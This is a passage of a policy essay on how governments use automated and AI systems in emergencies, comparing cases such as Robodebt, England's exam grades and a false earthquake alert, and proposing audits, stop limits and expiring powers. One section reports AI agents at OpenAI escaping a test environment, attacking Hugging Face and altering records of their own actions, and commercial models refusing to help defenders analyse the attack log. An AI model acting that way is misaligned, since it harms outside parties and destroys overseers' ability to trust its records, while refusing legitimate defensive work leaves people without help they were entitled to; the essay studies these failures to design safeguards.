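| England | Calculating exam grades | Schools' past results applied to individual students | 4 days | All lowered grades replaced at once | Minister and regulator apologised |
| Togo | Ranking people by poverty | Phone records a weak guide to poverty | No stop; error rates published after about 16 months | None for people missed in 2020 | The designers reported the errors themselves |

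In all of these cases, the software mostly did what its designers intended, but the design was wrong or too crude for the purpose. Court cases ended the schemes in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, and pressure from students, parents and teachers ended the one in England. The officials who handled individual files did not end any of the schemes. In four of the six cases, a missing reply or document counted against the person concerned.

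An emergency did not in itself make governments quicker or slower to correct mistakes. England, which could use teachers' grades instead, reversed its results within days, while California never restored its suspended payments as a group.

### What a week's delay can cost

Britain's experience of Covid-19 shows why governments want to act faster. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier. According to modelling, about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July. That figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, but preventing even a small fraction of those deaths would outweigh a great many wrong grades.

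It is less clear that AI would have saved that week. In early March, ministers did not know how far the virus had spread because of little testing and poor surveillance, and better analysis might have helped them. But the inquiry found that by 13 March it was clear that cases were several times higher than earlier estimates and that hospitals might be overwhelmed. The government already had this information when the lost week began on 16 March. In Wales that autumn, ministers received advice on 5 October that further restrictions were necessary, and their two-week lockdown began on 23 October. Faster analysis would not have shortened those 18 days unless ministers had also decided faster.

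AI-accelerated crisis response means using AI to assess, decide or act faster in an emergency than officials could alone. The British evidence suggests that AI would help most with assessment. Togo's experience supports this. Phone records gave its government a usable, if inaccurate, ranking of the rural poor long before it could have compiled a household register.

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) expects advanced AI to cause emergencies that are too fast and too technical for a government to handle without AI of its own. An agency can't develop the ability to use AI once a crisis has begun, because it first has to buy the systems, train staff and organise its data. If it has delayed this work, it may adopt AI in a rush, with little testing and few experts who can challenge the supplier. Vaintrob therefore considers slow, steady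 adoption safer than waiting.

Vaintrob cites evidence that private job advertisements in the United States were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and that the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. A year later, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up, though a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of it. The gap may therefore be narrowing in only some agencies. A commenter on *The AI Adoption Gap* on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted more about the disadvantages, such as governments becoming dependent on AI. Vaintrob discusses unsafe systems and the influence of AI companies, but she is more specific about how to speed up adoption than about when an agency should refuse it.

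California's experience supports her warning about haste, since the state stopped payments on over a million claims within weeks of hiring a firm to score them. Robodebt shows that time alone does not always make agencies careful. The Australian department had eighteen months between approval and full launch and still did not properly evaluate its pilots.

RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) proposes using AI to help policy keep up with events while leaving final decisions to policymakers and the public. That would preserve political responsibility but also delays like the Welsh one, so a government that wants to act faster has to change how its ministers decide as well as how its analysts work.

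### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two companies had to respond to an attack that software carried out largely by itself. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents (programs that do long tasks with little supervision) could exploit security flaws. The agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, but the first date comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

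| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents use two hijacked accounts to send unusual files to Hugging Face |
| 8 July | The main attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
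| 21 July | OpenAI takes responsibility in public |

OpenAI identified its agents 12 days after the main attack began and 68 days after the activity in May. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, said that catching the agents in May could have prevented the July attack. The researchers who examined the May activity found no evidence that it had led to a break-in, which weakens his case a little. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

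This delay happened because OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test, not because analysis was slow. For days, nobody there knew there was anything to analyse. On 17 July OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

A language model sorted Hugging Face's security alerts and helped staff detect the intrusion, and the company ended the attack two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Staff then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days by the company's own estimate in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The task suited AI well because staff could check the agents' reconstruction of events against the log.

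The company first tried commercial AI models, which refused to analyse the log because it contained real attack commands and their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff had to switch to a model they could run on their own computers. A health ministry might get a similar refusal if it asked a commercial model about a dangerous pathogen during an outbreak. It would need to test its tools on realistic material beforehand and keep an alternative ready.

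Twelve days is far less than the almost three years Australia took to end Robodebt after the charities' letter. But within a few days about 700 agents had joined the attack, and its peak had passed a week before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. The number of days until a fast system is stopped is therefore a poor measure of the damage, which also depends on how much the system does each day.

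### How many errors accumulate before a stop

A simple formula combines the two:

wrong decisions before the stop = decisions per week × share wrong × (weeks to detect + weeks to stop)

Suppose an agency makes 20,000 decisions a week, the number of letters Robodebt sent at its height. Suppose also, using invented figures, that one decision in ten is wrong and that the agency needs four weeks to detect the problem and another eight to stop it. The agency would make 20,000 × 0.10 × 12 = 24,000 wrong decisions. Correcting 300 a month, roughly the rate at which the Dutch foundation SGH handles claims, would take 80 months, or six years and eight months.

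| Change to the example | Wrong decisions before the stop | Months to repair at 300 a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24,000 | 80 |
| 5 per cent wrong instead of 10 | 12,000 | 40 |
| One week to detect instead of four | 18,000 | 60 |
| One week to stop instead of eight | 10,000 | About 33 |
| 1,000 decisions a week instead of 20,000 | 1,200 | 4 |

With these numbers, stopping the system within a week of detection prevents more errors than making it twice as accurate. Agencies and suppliers usually advertise accuracy, but they have more direct control over how quickly they stop. Starting with few decisions prevents the most errors, but 19,000 people a week then have to wait or use the old procedure.

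The formula assumes a steady pace and counts all errors equally, whether the error is a wrong grade that lasts four days or a debt that causes a family to lose its home. It also leaves out the possible benefits of a faster decision.

### When speed outweighs the errors

Suppose the same agency uses its system to pay emergency grants after a flood. In 12 weeks it decides 240,000 applications, all from people entitled to a grant. Staff working alone would have paid everyone correctly, but four weeks later. The system pays 216,000 people four weeks sooner, saving them 864,000 weeks of waiting in total, but wrongly refuses the other 24,000. It reduces total waiting time if those 24,000 people wait, on average, less than 36 weeks longer than they would have waited for staff (864,000 ÷ 24,000 = 36).

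Let s be the number of weeks saved, e the share of decisions that are wrong, and r the average extra wait in weeks for someone wrongly refused. Then speed reduces the total waiting time if

r < s(1 − e)/e.

The limit does not depend on the number of applicants, so it is the same for a town as for a whole country. With s = 4 and 10 per cent of decisions wrong (e = 0.10), the limit is 36 weeks. If 30 per cent were wrong, it would fall to about nine weeks.

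At 300 corrections a month, the last person in the example would wait 80 months and the average person about 40 months, or roughly 174 weeks. On average, grants would have come later than if the agency had never used the system. To bring the average wait for a correction down to 36 weeks, the agency would have to correct all the errors in about 72 weeks, or 333 a week, which is more than SGH manages in a month. An agency that wants to decide faster with AI therefore needs a much faster way to correct its mistakes, such as paying first and checking later when someone disputes a refusal.

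This calculation leaves out mistakes made by staff, which makes the system look worse by comparison. But it also understates the harm of long delays, because it counts 36 weeks without money for one person as no worse than four weeks for each of nine people, when a family that has gone without for 36 weeks may have lost its home.

Speed has almost no benefit when collecting welfare debts. A recipient is no better off for receiving a demand four weeks sooner, even if it is correct. The government gets its money earlier, which is worth something, but not enough to justify many false accusations.

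A decision that affects everyone at once, such as an evacuation, needs a different calculation. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C the harm that acting would cause if it is not. Acting is better on average if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C/(C + H).

If failing to act on a real danger is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, a 1 per cent probability of danger is enough to justify acting. A government that waited for proof would usually wait too long. But officials seldom know the probability, and each false alarm can do more harm than the last because people may stop responding after several.

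### Where the comparison with welfare debts fails

Earthquake warnings have little in common with Robodebt. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's early warning system, sends alerts without waiting for a person to approve them, because a warning is useful only in the seconds before the shaking arrives. On 4 December 2025 it warned of a magnitude-5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. People hundreds of miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area received the alert, according to a letter that members of Congress wrote six days later to ask for an explanation (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025).

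FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* reported that staff on 24-hour watch checked the data after the earthquake alert went out and withdrew it. A member of the ShakeAlert team told KQED that the system had never before delivered an entirely false alert. The mistake caused confusion, but nobody had to disprove anything, and one correction was enough for everyone. Human review after the event was reasonable here because the decision was urgent, protective and easy to reverse.

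The cause of the false alert is still a warning. ShakeAlert needs readings from at least four sensors, which should prevent a single fault from triggering an alarm. Five stations gave false readings that day, and USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traced three of them to the same faulty communications with Reno. That bad connection and one unrelated fault were enough to meet the four-sensor minimum. A government that uses one AI system to check another runs a similar risk if both systems use the same incomplete file or the same wrong rule.

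Robodebt was a slow process that took money from individuals, whereas many crisis decisions are urgent and meant to protect whole groups of people. It is therefore a poor argument against automatic flood warnings or AI forecasts of hospital admissions. It is much more relevant to the individual decisions that a crisis also produces, such as who loses a payment on suspicion of fraud. California's suspensions happened in an emergency, and for the people affected they were much like a robodebt.

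Current AI can also give reasons in ordinary language, which the software in all six cases could not. A language model could have written an explanation for each Robodebt recipient, but the explanation might have been wrong. For example, it might have plausibly attributed a student's false debt to undeclared work, when the true reason was that a program had divided her yearly wages by 26, which she could have refuted in a minute.

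*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the quality of AI advice in personal crises. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians had written the messages of a person in distress, and scored the replies against criteria specific to each conversation. The best model met 88.4 per cent of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4 per cent. The clinicians' own replies met 98.7 per cent, though clinicians had also written the criteria.

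In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one step needed to connect the person with help. These conversations were about mental health, so the results are weak evidence of how models would perform in floods or epidemics. But officials should not assume that a model which describes an emergency correctly has also listed everything they need to do. They can catch omissions by comparing its advice with a checklist written beforehand.

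### Safeguards for a fast system

Vaintrob argues that agencies will drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when they most need them. She recommends a few strong safeguards that are easy to apply and can stay in place during an emergency. The six cases give some idea of which safeguards are worth the effort.

Australia did not consult its Solicitor-General about income averaging until 2019, but a government can get that kind of legal advice before an emergency begins. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) suggest working through many different scenarios. For example, if an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented computers, who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let that agency order a shutdown?

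In a pilot study, researchers judged that governments could seldom use the capabilities needed in a disaster in time unless they had prepared them beforehand. This is weak evidence, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They also found that the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries was useful under most of the strategies they compared. If that holds up, a government could start by building these abilities without first agreeing on which disaster is most likely. Planning for a single scenario is risky. Influenza headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country's preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19.

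Legal authority does not make a rule humane. Dutch courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, and a government might obtain clear legal authority for a disastrous policy.

**Governments should try reversible steps first.** In California, the 30 days' notice that the legislature's analysts favoured would have been a reversible step. With a spreading disease, mild measures work only if they come early. The British government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March 2020 and had to order a lockdown a week later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thought that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It also credited Scotland's quick, strict local measures that autumn with avoiding a nationwide lockdown. Governments that want to start with reversible steps therefore have reason to act sooner.

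Introducing an automated system in stages can expose errors before they affect many people. If the Australian department had compared the debts from its last Robodebt trial with payslips, it would probably have found the error while there were few people to repay. A gradual start isn't always possible, though. England's students all needed their grades in time for university places, and a slow start after a flood leaves people without money. In these situations, the government can test the system on past cases instead, provided outsiders can examine the test, as they could not with Ofqual's grading model.

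Random audits can detect a high error rate with few reviewers, which makes them practical even in an emergency. If one decision in ten is wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 4 per cent chance of containing no errors (0.9 to the power of 30). A weekly sample of 100 would contain about ten errors on average. At two hours a case, reviewing that sample would take 200 hours, the work of just over five full-time reviewers. Reviewing all 20,000 decisions would take more than a thousand.

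An audit works only if the auditors use different evidence from the system's and question the rule itself, as Michigan's investigators failed to do with averaged wages. Newer systems can also alter the evidence. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request and found that the agents had altered records of their own actions. Auditors of such agents have to collect evidence that the agents cannot change, for example by telephoning the people affected.

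An automated system used in a crisis needs a named official who can stop it. When a wrong earthquake alert went out, staff on duty could withdraw it. Hugging Face has changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. But authority alone is not enough. Australian ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time, but only by admitting a mistake and giving up the savings.

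An agency can make this easier by setting a limit before the launch, for instance that the official must suspend the system if more than five of 100 audited decisions are wrong. People may still argue about what counts as wrong, but once they have agreed to the limit, they will find it harder to argue that ten errors are acceptable.

The official also needs a replacement for the system. California's staff were already far behind in the summer of 2020, so switching off every automatic decision would have left even more people waiting. Vaintrob recommends backup systems and qualified staff who can take over. An agency with too few staff could continue existing payments during a suspension and stop only new refusals and demands for money.

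The British inquiry recommends time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to parliament on their use. The same rules could apply to emergency software. If its fraud scores had been set to expire automatically, California's department might have had to show whether they worked before the governor proposed to keep paying for them.

If a system pays emergency aid, only its power to refuse, suspend or reclaim money should expire, because a missed renewal deadline could otherwise cut off people who depend on the aid. Renewal can also become a formality. Australian ministers would very probably have renewed Robodebt in 2017, since the Ombudsman's report was favourable. They would have found this harder if the law had first required them to publish an error rate from a random sample of debts.
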